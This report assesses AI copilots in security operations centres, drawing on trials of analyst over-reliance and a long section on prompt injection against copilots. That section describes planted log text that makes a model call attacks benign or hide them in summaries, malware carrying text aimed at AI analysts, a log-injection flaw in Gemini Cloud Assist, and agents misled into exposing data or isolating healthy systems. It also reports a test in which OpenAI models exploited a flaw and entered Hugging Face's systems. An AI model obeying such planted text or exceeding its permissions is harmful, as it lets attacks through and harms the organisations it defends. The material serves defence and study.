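The discovery of the SolarWinds intrusion in 2020 involved several of these difficulties. Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of the security firm FireEye, described how the discovery began in a February 2021 interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. FireEye employees needed a code from their phone to log in. Security staff looked at one employee's login and noticed that the person had two phones registered. They called the employee, who had not registered the second one.

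At triage, this would have looked like a login with the correct password and a valid code, to an account with an extra phone. People often replace their phones, and many have a second one for work. A copilot with access to the records could have pointed out the new phone and suggested asking the account holder about it, but it could not have determined from the login alone that the phone belonged to an intruder.

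The rest of the incident was much harder to recognise. FireEye's December 2020 technical account traces the intrusion to Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring program. Attackers had hidden a back door in Orion updates, which SolarWinds then signed and distributed as usual from spring 2020. The back door could wait up to two weeks before contacting the attackers, and it disguised its messages as Orion's normal traffic. The attackers gave their machines names copied from the victim's network and mostly used internet addresses in the victim's country. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

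Analysts often treat activity from trusted management software as routine, and a copilot that learns from past decisions would probably do the same. In this incident, the attackers got in through the trusted software. A rule about logins from new countries would not have helped much either.

Human analysts also missed the SolarWinds attack for months, even though the company estimated that as many as 18,000 customers had installed an affected update. A fair test would therefore compare a copilot with ordinary analysts as well as with the FireEye analysts who found the attack.

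The FireEye case can't show what a copilot would have done, because today's products did not exist in 2020. Replaying the attack now would be a poor test, because the training data of a model trained on public text very probably includes reports of it. FireEye's success does show that it is worth contacting an account's owner about a small anomaly, and a centre can require this step with or without a copilot.

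### Has anyone tested copilots on rare, serious incidents?

There seems to be no published study of how often copilots miss or mishandle rare, serious incidents in working centres. Apart from practitioners' judgement, the closest evidence comes from exercises that share only some features of such incidents.

Ransomware exercises can test whether a copilot can follow an attack that is new to a centre but well known elsewhere. Both SIABench and ExCyTIn-Bench include ransomware, and ExCyTIn-Bench models its version on a real campaign from 2021. A copilot that can't reconstruct such an attack from complete evidence is unlikely to do so from partial evidence. A good score is weaker evidence that the copilot could follow an attack that uses a new method, because the model may know the usual sequence of a ransomware attack from its training data.

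The SIABench paper also reports results on a few exercises that appeared after the models' training data ended. One involved a compromised industrial control device, the kind of equipment that runs pumps and power stations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each answered four of its ten questions correctly. This exercise is closer to a serious, unfamiliar incident than most of the benchmark, but it is only one exercise, and both models are now old. GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions correctly across four other recent exercises, three of them rated easy.

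The small number of incidents also limits what these benchmarks can show. By the same calculation as for staged attacks, a copilot that solved all 25 SIABench incidents could still have a true failure rate of up to 11%, and one that solved all eight ExCyTIn-Bench attacks could have one of up to 31%. As with staged attacks, these upper bounds don't apply to unfamiliar kinds of incident.

None of these exercises measures the consequences of a decision. An agent that names the wrong server loses a point, but isolating the wrong server in a hospital could interrupt patient care while the intruder remains on another machine. The benchmarks also don't include a team that has worked through the night, disagrees about the cause, and has to decide before all the evidence is in.

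A better study would stage new attacks over several days in a realistic company network, with some records missing and with employees the team could phone. The researchers would randomly assign experienced teams to work with or without a copilot. They would record which parts of the attack each team missed, how long containment took, and how often a team shut down something it should have left running. Such a study would be expensive and could include only a few attacks, but it would measure how well people and copilots handle a serious incident together.

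## Do analysts notice when the copilot is wrong?

Analysts often fail to notice a copilot's mistakes, especially when it wrongly calls an attack harmless. In the best experiment so far, professional analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that an AI agent had labelled harmless, while analysts working without the agent missed 17% of them. The agent's wrong "malicious" labels made no clear difference. The experiment covered only phishing emails, and there is much less evidence about longer investigations.

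Researchers call it over-reliance, or automation bias, when people accept a system's output without the checking it needs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for weaknesses in software, borrows the distinction between errors of commission and errors of omission from research on people. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, for example by isolating a healthy laptop, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the system didn't flag it.

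### Microsoft's phishing trial

Staff at large organisations can report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails each week, most of them harmless. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* tested whether Microsoft's agent helps analysts sort them. Its author, James Bono, works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

The trial began with 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant mistakes for analysts to notice. For a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365, for example, he changed the agent's verdict to harmless and attached its explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. He made sure no detail in the explanation obviously contradicted the malicious email.

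Each of 167 outside security analysts judged 25 emails, five of them malicious. The agent missed one malicious email and wrongly flagged one harmless one, so it caught four of the five malicious emails, and four of the five emails it flagged were malicious. Bono chose these rates to match Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples.

He randomly divided the analysts into three groups. The control group of 52 got the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The "aware" group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and got the five flagged emails first. The "blind" group of 59 got the emails in the same order as the aware group but didn't know an agent had sorted them. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and a correct answer on a malicious email earned four times as many points as one on a harmless email.

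The table shows how often analysts in the control and aware groups judged an email wrongly.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts' errors without the agent | Analysts' errors with the verdict shown | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 18% | 12% | No |
| "Harmless", correct | 35% | 14% | Yes |
| "Malicious", wrong | 48% | 54% | No |
| "Harmless", wrong | 17% | 46% | Yes |

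Each analyst saw only one planted error of each type, so the last row compares about nine of 52 analysts with about 26 of 56. The gap is still too large to attribute to chance. Trust in the agent's "harmless" verdicts seems to explain both significant results, since it led analysts to the same answer as the agent, whether that answer was right or wrong.

Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts, based partly on the aware group spending longer on malicious emails than the control group. That is reasonable, but the result for emails the agent wrongly called malicious is imprecise. By a rough calculation, the agent's true effect on the error rate could be anywhere from a 13-percentage-point decrease to a 25-point increase. About half of each group got these emails wrong, so analysts weren't good at judging them even without the agent.

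Analysts may have had several reasons to trust "harmless" verdicts more. The trial's instructions gave the aware group accuracy figures of about 95% for "harmless" verdicts and 80% for "malicious" ones. The explanations also differed in how easily analysts could check them. One "malicious" explanation cited a fake DocuSign message whose link led to another company's domain, which an analyst can check in seconds. A "harmless" explanation mostly listed what the agent had not found, which an analyst can confirm only by searching again.

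The order of the emails may have mattered too, because every email labelled "harmless" came after the flagged ones. The blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its error rates would help separate these causes, but the paper doesn't report them.

### Where the time savings come from

In the trial's headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, as was the case with the original 93 emails, and that analysts never look at emails it classifies as harmless. If the agent has 80% precision and recall and a fifth of the emails are malicious, the figure falls to 3.1 times as many.

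In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from skipping the emails that the agent classified as harmless. The rest came from seeing its verdicts and explanations. Analysts in the trial reviewed all 25 emails, so Bono later calculated the effect of skipping some of them.

The agent also improved accuracy, mainly by reducing false positives. With the 80% agent, the F1 score rose from 0.53 to 0.77. Recall was lower, at 70% compared with 79% in the control group, but adjusting for analysts' experience reduced the estimated gap to four percentage points, which could be due to chance.

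The paper's timing table gives its figures in seconds, which can't be right. It lists 2.8 seconds per malicious email, 1.8 per harmless one and 50.5 in total for the aware group. Five emails at 2.8 and 20 at 1.8 add up to 50, so the figures make sense if they are minutes and the total covers the whole queue.

### Should analysts skip the emails that the agent calls harmless?

Bono thinks the agent should close these emails without an analyst's review, and Microsoft's product already does. He argues that analysts usually agree with the agent, so a review takes a lot of time and adds little protection. But his own data suggest that a review, though it would take a lot of time, would catch a worthwhile number of attacks.

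Suppose staff report 100 malicious emails, and the agent flags 80 of them. Analysts confirm 88% of those, or about 70. If the agent closes the emails it judges "harmless" without an analyst seeing them, the other 20 malicious emails get through. If analysts also check those emails with the agent's verdict shown, they catch 54% of the 20, which brings the total caught to about 81.

If the share of malicious emails is the same as in the original 93, the 100 malicious emails would arrive with about 745 harmless ones. If the agent also has 80% precision, it would wrongly flag 20 of the harmless emails. Analysts would then have about 745 unflagged emails to check.

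| Emails the agent calls harmless | Malicious emails caught, of 100 | Extra analyst time | Extra false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed unseen | 70 | None | None |
| Checked with the verdict shown | 81 | 23 hours | About 100 |
| Checked with the verdict hidden | 87 | 30 hours | About 250 |

The last row uses the control group's speed and error rates. It may be optimistic, because analysts who know the agent has already cleared a batch of emails may read them less carefully, even if they can't see the verdicts.

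When analysts check emails with the copilot's verdict shown, they spend about two hours per extra malicious email caught, or about $160 at the $75 an hour assumed earlier. If each extra false positive takes another 20 minutes to resolve, the cost rises to about $390. The review would then pay for itself if at least one in 130 missed emails led to a fraudulent payment of $50,000.

Many missed emails do much less harm than that. The person who reported the email already suspected it, so the main danger is that a colleague received the same message and believed it. The trial didn't measure this harm, so it can't establish that closing missed emails unseen is the best policy for every centre. A finance department that often receives fake invoices might reasonably decide to pay for the review.

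However, a live review might catch fewer than 11 extra emails. Bono planted the wrong "harmless" verdicts on emails that most unaided analysts recognised as malicious. An agent's genuine mistakes are probably on harder emails, which analysts would also be more likely to miss. The participants also had a financial reason to be accurate and only 25 emails to judge, while an analyst near the end of a shift may have neither advantage.

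### What analysts corrected in a working SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts at a large university used a copilot on real alerts. During a 14-month study, two of the researchers joined the university's SOC as tier 1 analysts and built the copilot around the SOC's existing work. It ran searches and drafted reports, but only an analyst could close a ticket, the centre's record of an alert. Six analysts used the copilot for 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026.

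| Copilot's draft verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Analysts overruled some of the copilot's "malicious" verdicts but none of its 38 "benign" ones. The researchers argue that analysts' corrections ease the worry about over-reliance, but nearly all the corrections were in one direction, and nobody independently checked who was right. Attacks are rare enough that all the "benign" verdicts may well have been correct. If so, analysts had no missed attack to notice, and the study can't show whether they would have noticed one.

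Analysts reused at least part of the copilot's text in 98 of the 108 reports. On 91 tickets, they sent the copilot no further messages after asking it to investigate. One analyst did catch an invented web address in a draft by asking where it had come from. The address appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result, but in the draft it looked the same as one the copilot had really found.

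The researchers gave access only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered more experienced, to reduce the risk of the copilot's mistakes being overlooked. All had worked there for at least six months, so the results may be better than a centre would get with new recruits.

### Wrong advice and confident wording

In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) compared 11 master's students who worked unaided with 10 who could use any language model. They report that the models helped with routine decisions. On one legitimate email, for example, 88% of the group with models gave the right answer, compared with 18% of the unaided group. They also report that the models could encourage over-reliance, particularly in less resilient students.

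The evidence that students followed wrong advice on harder tasks is weak. It comes mainly from one question, on which several students in the group with models failed to choose "threat intelligence sharing", in which organisations tell each other about attacks. The paper doesn't report what advice those students received. It also contradicts itself about another defence, redundancy, which means keeping spare systems and copies of data. The text says that students with models often matched redundancy to the wrong threats, but the chart shows that all of them matched it to ransomware, a threat it helps against. The researchers don't describe assigning students to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

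The group that used models also gave more uniform answers. Its plans for preventing and containing attacks were broader, but they left out some useful ideas from the unaided group, such as fingerprint sign-in. If two analysts consult the same model before agreeing that an alert is harmless, their agreement is weaker evidence that it is harmless than if they had worked separately.

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), Tariq, Singh and colleagues directly recorded how people responded to wrong advice. In their study for Australia's CSIRO, 34 people judged emails with help from Llama 2 7B, and 24 people judged network traffic with help from GPT-4. None was a professional security analyst, and both models are now old.

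| What the participant did | Email cases | Network traffic cases |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong answer after correct advice | 14 | 14 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite correct advice | 8 | 6 |
| Changed a right answer after wrong advice | 3 | 5 |

The advice did more good than harm, and participants ignored correct advice more often than they gave up a right answer for a wrong one. In the network traffic task, participants caught 75% of the attacks with GPT-4 and 59% alone, while GPT-4 by itself caught 50%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone did the task alone first.

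In the email task, the odds that a participant followed the assistant's advice were nearly five times as high when its verdict was worded definitively. A wrong answer is therefore more dangerous in confident language than with a suitable warning, although some participants also ignored correct answers that were worded cautiously.

### People miss rare attacks too

A fair judgement of copilots also has to consider the mistakes people make without them. The control group in Microsoft's trial missed about one in five malicious emails, even though such emails made up a fifth of the queue, a much higher share than attacks make up in most alert queues.

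*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested whether people perform worse when fewer alerts are real. The 52 participants came from computing courses, related mailing lists and the IT security office at a US university. They judged simulated alerts about "impossible travel", in which an account signs in from two cities faster than anyone could travel between them. A guide explained how to recognise innocent causes, such as a privacy service that hides the user's location.

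Everyone judged 50 alerts. For one group, 25 were real, and for the other, only seven were.

| Result | 25 real alerts in 50 | 7 real alerts in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Median recall | 83% | 86% |
| Median precision | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for all alerts | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Average share of alerts judged correctly | 75% | 76% |

The change in the base rate would produce much of the fall in precision even if people's judgement stayed the same. The first group's average recall and precision imply that its members wrongly escalated about a fifth of harmless alerts. If they had performed the same way on 43 harmless alerts and seven real ones, about 39% of their escalations would have been real, close to the second group's average of 42%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rare attacks slow people down than that they make people worse at telling real alerts from false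 ones.

It also found no significant difference in recall, although an estimate based on seven real alerts is imprecise. The paper contrasts this result with a 2018 study by Sawyer and Hancock, who found that people became worse at detecting malicious emails as those emails became rarer. That decline appeared only when about 1% of emails were malicious. Attacks make up 0.1% of the 10,000 alerts on the illustrative day.

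A copilot changes how often analysts see attacks among the alerts they review. On that day, about one in 57 of the alerts it escalates is real, compared with one in 1,000 in the full queue. Analysts should find the escalated alerts easier to handle, but anyone who spot-checks the alerts the copilot closes will almost never see an attack.

The copilot's "harmless" verdict may also influence the reviewer. By the earlier calculation, a reviewer checking 100 closed alerts a day would need more than nine months to have a 95% chance of drawing a missed attack. If the reviewer recognises only 54% of such attacks, as in Microsoft's trial, they would need about 17 months to have the same chance of finding one.

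### Could analysts lose their skills?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators took over when the automatic controls couldn't cope. Operators who seldom ran the plant by hand would lose some of their skill, yet the unusual problems left to them required the most skill. She also warned that later operators would lack the practice that the first operators of an automated plant had gained by running it manually.

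A SOC could have the same problem. By closing many harmless alerts, a tier 1 analyst learns what the company's backup script normally does and which employees travel often. If a copilot closes those alerts instead, the analyst may not know enough about normal activity to recognise a subtle attack. The university SOC could rely on analysts with at least six months' experience to check its copilot. A centre that gives a copilot to every recruit on the first day may eventually have nobody with much experience working without one.

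There are signs that analysts can come to depend on a copilot. Near the end of the study by Banstola and colleagues, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That describes a habit, and the analyst may still have been able to do the work alone. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which fluent AI help gave people a strong sense of understanding but the least learning, which may be another warning.

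On the other hand, people can learn from a copilot. Tariq and colleagues found that people who began the email task with an assistant kept improving when they later worked alone. But that test covered only a few emails in one session, and the improvement may have come from practice. None of these studies tested analysts' unaided work before and after months with a copilot, so they don't show whether analysts lose or gain skills.

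A centre could find out by having its analysts judge a varied set of old alerts without the copilot every few months. It could also use some of the time saved on triage to practise with staged attacks. In a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues, described in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, people who trained on alerts of which 52% were real later caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than people who trained on alerts of which 12% were real. Training that includes many attacks may therefore give analysts practice they don't get on ordinary shifts.

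### Hiding the verdict at first

One remedy is to ask analysts for their own verdict before showing them the copilot's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. Microsoft's trial suggests that the benefit could be large, since analysts who never saw the wrong "harmless" verdicts missed far fewer malicious emails. However, no group in that trial gave its own verdict before seeing the agent's.

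Hiding the verdict also removes help in recognising harmless emails. Without it, analysts wrongly called 35% of these emails malicious, compared with 14% when they saw that the agent had correctly cleared them. Showing the verdict after analysts give their first answer might prevent some of these errors, but it might also persuade them to abandon correct suspicions. The centre should therefore record the analyst's first answer and have someone recheck any alert that the analyst suspected and the copilot cleared.

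The method works only if analysts can't guess the copilot's verdict. If the copilot puts suspicious alerts at the top of the queue, an analyst who reaches the bottom can tell that it cleared the rest, so the centre would have to mix some cleared alerts in with the flagged ones. The centre would also lose much of the time the copilot saves, so the method makes most sense for a sample of alerts or for types where a miss would be very harmful.

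### Showing evidence instead of a recommendation

A copilot can also present evidence and leave the verdict to the analyst. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that selects relevant information about a network alert and shows evidence for and against each possible type of activity. With its help, 13 people who were not SOC analysts classified alerts 21% more accurately and 24% faster. The study compared this help with no help, so it doesn't show whether leaving out the verdict was better than including one. The researchers also warn that delaying a recommendation can lead to under-reliance, because experienced analysts who distrust AI may ignore good advice.

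Evidence helps most when an analyst can check it quickly. *Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. An explanation that only sounds sensible may make a wrong verdict more convincing, as the borrowed explanations in Microsoft's trial may have done.

Analysts at the university SOC at first distrusted text descriptions of search results, and used the copilot for only three tickets in its first four weeks. The researchers then added automatic screenshots of the pages behind each search, and analysts used the copilot for 105 more tickets. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the reports on those tickets.

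A screenshot shows that the copilot didn't invent a result, but not that it ran the right search. In the `/old-backup/` example, a screenshot of the empty search would have been genuine but misleading. The copilot should also list the important searches it has not run, so an analyst can see what it missed without repeating the whole investigation.

### Stating uncertainty

Since people follow confident advice more readily, a copilot should sound less certain when its evidence is weak. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, also found this effect in a simulated SOC. They report that people who saw a misleading recommendation early on remained sceptical even after the system improved, while early successes led others to accept its advice almost automatically. They give no counts or effect sizes. They also say that everyone saw the same alerts and recommendations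 in the same order, so it is unclear how only some people saw an early error.

Warnings become less useful if they appear too often. The university's copilot marked 40 of its 108 tickets as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 were alerts about Cloudflare tunnels, which make a program on one's own computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often set these up, but the copilot didn't have that information. Analysts also deleted the copilot's statement of uncertainty from 26 reports. They may have had good reasons, but anyone who later read those reports would not have known that the copilot had flagged uncertainty.

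The simulation by Chowdhury and Tanvir adds little evidence for uncertainty labels in particular. Their system marked an alert as highly uncertain if its chance of being an attack was between 45% and 55%, and always escalated such alerts. But it already escalated every alert with a chance above 9.1%, so the label never changed which alerts it escalated.

A centre can test any of these remedies on its own analysts by attaching wrong "harmless" verdicts to staged attacks, provided that analysts know such tests take place. About 40 judgements with the remedy and 40 without it would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Microsoft's trial. The test should also include harmless alerts and record false positives and time taken, because otherwise a remedy that just made analysts suspicious of everything would look like a success.

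## How can attackers exploit the copilot itself?

Attackers can try to cause wrong verdicts because a copilot reads text that they write. Their main method is prompt injection, planting text in data that a language model reads and hoping the model will follow it as an instruction. In tests, planted text has changed a model's verdicts. Some malware authors have started to include such text in their code, but neither of the two cases described below shows that it worked.

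People who work in SOCs already worry about attacks on the copilot itself. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. The researchers had left attack methods such as prompt injection off their list of risks to discuss, but participants kept bringing them up. These interviews are evidence that practitioners are concerned, but they don't measure how often such attacks happen.

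### Why a copilot is exposed

To investigate an alert about an accountant, a copilot might read her emails, the names of files on her laptop and the company's sign-in logs. An attacker outside the company can insert text into all three. Even a failed sign-in can add the attacker's text to a log, because many systems record the username that was typed. When the copilot retrieves these records, that text enters the same prompt as the vendor's instructions.

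In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. Databases have a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it by telling the database which part of a request is the command and which part is data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next word fragment from all the text it has received. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

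He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using its permissions on their behalf when they lack those permissions themselves. The possible damage depends on what the model is permitted to do. eSentire's GPT-4 assistant could see only what analysts pasted in, so text planted by an attacker could have done little more than mislead the analyst. An agent that searches mailboxes could also disclose their contents, and one that disables accounts could lock out the wrong people.

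### Planted text that changes a verdict

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often planted text misleads a model that reads security logs. They generated artificial attack records and added text to a field an attacker could control. They asked GPT-4o mini to classify each record, summarise it or recommend a response. They tested four kinds of planted text against four setups, with 120 attack records in each combination.

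The table shows how often the most effective kind of text succeeded at each task.

| Defence | Attack classified as benign | Summary hid or played down the attack | No action recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted data | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Fields marked, suspicious phrases removed | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Fields marked, answers limited to fixed options | 33% | 38% | 20% |

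The planted text caused these errors, not the difficulty of the records. Two of the four kinds of planted text never led to a wrong classification, so the model could recognise the attacks.

Pandey and Bhujang report that the average success rate of attacks fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% when the model's answers were limited to fixed options. These averages include kinds of planted text that hardly ever worked. An attacker would presumably use whichever kind works best, so the table is a better guide to the risk than the averages. The table also shows that limiting the answers can't solve the problem, because planted text can still affect which option the model picks.

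Summaries were the easiest to corrupt and may be the hardest to check. In the 96% case, the model left the attack out, described it more mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act. It almost never called the attack benign outright, so a centre that checked only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of these errors.

GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and the logs were artificial, so the rates could be very different for a current product. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator based on earlier research. The simulator predicted that one kind of text would fool an undefended classifier 92% of the time, but that text never fooled GPT-4o mini, so results from one model don't reliably predict results from another.

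If an analyst makes the final decision, a corrupted verdict does harm only when the analyst accepts it. But analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial often accepted wrong "harmless" verdicts, so their review would be an unreliable defence.

### Malware with text for AI analysts

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early attempt to mislead AI analysis. In June 2025 somebody uploaded a malicious Windows program to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products. The program contained text meant to make an AI model report that it had found no malware. The attempt failed against both models the researchers tested, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. The program seemed unfinished, and the researchers could only guess at its author's motives, but they expected more attempts and better ones.

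A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a much more capable program for Apple computers. It can steal browser data and a copy of the user's password store, and it lets its operator run commands remotely. The researchers, at the security vendor SentinelOne, linked it with high confidence to North Korean activity. The program contains a long block of text designed to make an AI tool abandon or refuse the analysis. SentinelLABS doesn't report testing the text on any model, so its report doesn't show whether the text would work.

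A tool that stops with an error is less dangerous than one that declares a malicious file harmless, as long as the centre treats the error as a reason to investigate. If failed analyses go to the bottom of the queue, the attacker benefits almost as much from an error as from a wrong verdict.

### Disclosure of sensitive records

A SOC copilot may have access to private emails, sign-in histories and lists of weaknesses that the company hasn't fixed. An attacker could plant text that leads the copilot to retrieve some of this information and put it somewhere the attacker can see it.

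Researchers at the security company Tenable (2025) found a flaw of this general kind in Gemini Cloud Assist, an assistant that can summarise logs for Google's cloud customers. An outsider could place text in a log that would affect the summary and show the user a link to a fraudulent page. According to SC Media's *Trio of Google Gemini vulnerabilities uncovered*, the flaw could also have led the assistant to query sensitive cloud resources. Google had fixed the flaw by the time Tenable published its report in September 2025.

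Google's fix was to stop showing clickable links in log summaries. Ordinary software can enforce that rule no matter how the attacker words the planted text. But the model still reads the text, and the rule makes only one harmful result less likely. An assistant with other ways to send information out would need a safeguard for each.

### Containment turned against the defender

An agent that can isolate machines or disable accounts gives attackers another way to cause disruption. They could try to make it act against healthy systems by planting text for it to read or by making an innocent account look compromised. Older automation that locks an account after several wrong passwords has a similar weakness, because anyone who knows the username can lock out the account's owner.

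This could do serious harm during an attack. If the agent disabled the incident responders' accounts, they would lose time while the intruder carried on. In a factory or hospital, isolating an important server might be the attacker's whole aim.

None of the studies or cases here documents an attacker provoking containment through a SOC copilot, so this risk is an inference from the permissions that such agents hold. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives a hypothetical example of the same problem with a purchasing agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. These actions appear in the logs as the work of a trusted agent, which delays detection. Provoked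 containment could be hard to investigate for the same reason, since the logs would show the centre's own agent working as intended.

### Why serious incidents are the most exposed

A well-funded group planning to spend months inside a company's network has much more reason to study that company's copilot than someone sending thousands of ordinary phishing emails. The group may be able to buy the same product, read the public documentation and try different texts on it until one works.

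That preparation reduces the benefit of having several chances to catch an attack. Suppose planted text has a 33% chance of making the copilot close an alert, and an attack sets off five alerts. If the verdicts were independent, the chance of the copilot closing all five would be about one in 250. But text that exploits a weakness in the model may work on all five for the same reason.

Attackers may also get better at finding such weaknesses. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a test in which OpenAI's models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in other software, then gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards for the test. An attacker with a comparable model could presumably use it to look for flaws in security products.

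One weakness can also affect many centres at once, because copies of the same product may make the same mistake, whereas analysts at different companies will often make different ones. Microsoft's background agent alone runs for tens of thousands of organisations. A shared product does let the vendor correct a flaw for everybody, as Google did, but only after somebody discovers it.

### Treating retrieved text as data

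The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) advises organisations to add safeguards against prompt injection when they feed logs and files into AI systems. A copilot's developers can label this text as untrusted, tell the model not to follow instructions in it, and filter out suspicious phrases. These steps reduced the risk in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, but it remained substantial.

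Filters are easy to overestimate. David C points out that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, and advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

A filter that silently deletes planted text also destroys useful evidence. Few legitimate log entries contain instructions for a security copilot, so an entry that does is a good reason to escalate the alert. This rule would cause some false alarms, for example when an employee receives a newsletter about prompt injection, but an analyst could clear most of them quickly.

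### Giving the copilot fewer permissions

Because some planted text will get through, David C recommends limiting what a misled model can do. He endorses the rule that a model should have no more permissions than the person whose text it is processing. A stranger who emails a company's accountant has no right to search the company's mailboxes, so a model reading that email shouldn't be able to search them either.

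A SOC can't follow this rule strictly with a single agent, because the agent has to read attackers' text and search private records in the same investigation. It can divide the work instead. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate roles for agents that read and agents that act, with clear boundaries between them. For example, one model could read the suspicious email and pass on only the sender's address and a few yes-or-no answers. A separate program would then run a fixed set of searches for that address. This limits how much private data can leak, but the first model can still give a wrong answer, and the second program can't follow up on an unexpected detail in the email.

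The joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate also recommends that agents have no write access to logs, so that a misled agent can't erase the evidence. Attackers may also provoke an agent into isolating machines. To limit this, a centre could use ordinary software to cap how many machines the agent isolates in an hour. A low cap would slow the response to fast-moving ransomware, so staff would need a quick way to raise it.

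The joint guidance also says organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Most SOC records are sensitive, so a strict reading would rule out many of the agents now on sale. The Australian agency's own guidance from the same month is more permissive. It describes AI sorting alerts and running response playbooks, with people overseeing high-impact decisions. A centre that wants to follow both could start with an agent that investigates a few types of low-severity alert but can't close them.

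### Evidence and approval

A copilot should cite the records behind its verdict, as AIDA has to, so that an analyst or another program can check them. Pandey and Bhujang recommend this for any verdict of "benign". Citations guard against invented evidence, but not against false information in genuine records. If an intruder plants a false note in a log that the IT department approved a command, the copilot can cite the note accurately and still reach the wrong verdict.

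The interface should therefore show who could have written each piece of evidence. The company's own server usually records the time of a request, but the sender chooses much of its text. A "harmless" verdict is much safer if it is based on evidence the attacker can't control, such as a record in the IT department's separate system for approving changes. An intruder who has taken over an administrator's account may be able to falsify that record too, which is another reason serious incidents are harder.

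Requiring human approval before disruptive actions can stop attackers from provoking containment through the copilot, but only if the approver sees more than the copilot's account. An analyst who approves a request after reading only a corrupted summary adds little protection. The original alert and the cited records should appear next to the request.

### A detector that doesn't use a language model

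Text planted for a language model has no effect on a rule that never interprets it. For example, Apple's built-in malware protection recognises the Gaslight program by its hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. But even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, so this method can miss altered copies. None of VirusTotal's static scanners, which examine files without running them, detected the program when SentinelLABS published its analysis.

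Rules based on behaviour are harder to evade. A centre could alert on any unfamiliar program that copies the password store, whatever the program's file contains. But rules can raise many false alarms and miss new methods, two of the reasons centres bought copilots.

The second detector helps only if its alerts reach a person. If the copilot can close them before an analyst sees them, an attacker may need to mislead only the copilot. A centre should therefore reserve at least some of these alerts for analysts.

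A security operations centre should also prepare for the copilot to fail or be manipulated by an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to test how they would keep defending themselves if that happened. A team that discovers planted text during an incident may have to switch the copilot off, find every alert it closed after reading that text, and review those alerts by hand. The team can find those alerts only if it has logged what the copilot read and did. David C also recommends logging this information because attackers will probably need several attempts to get their text right, and the failed attempts may expose them.

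## Which decisions should stay with people?

People should make the decisions that could badly disrupt the organisation, such as stopping a production system or disabling an administrator's account. Automation can reasonably handle actions that are easy to reverse and where somebody would soon notice a mistake, such as isolating one laptop. The centre also has to decide in advance what happens if an urgent decision needs a person and nobody answers. These recommendations are inferences from practitioners' views, two real incidents and the experiments on copilots and analysts. Nobody seems to have tested them together as a policy.

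### What practitioners say

Thurner and colleagues held their 25 interviews between January 2025 and April 2026, with analysts, engineers, managers and people who stage attacks. All participants had used language models. Most valued the models for repetitive text work, such as writing reports and summarising news about threats. A majority rejected them for core security decisions, such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Participants thought models could be useful in triage, but most wanted an assistant rather than an automatic system.

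Participants rated over-reliance highest of five risks, above hallucination (false or invented statements by the model). They worried most that an analyst who trusted the model would let a real attack through. The researchers chose the five risks, so the result doesn't show that over-reliance is the greatest risk overall.

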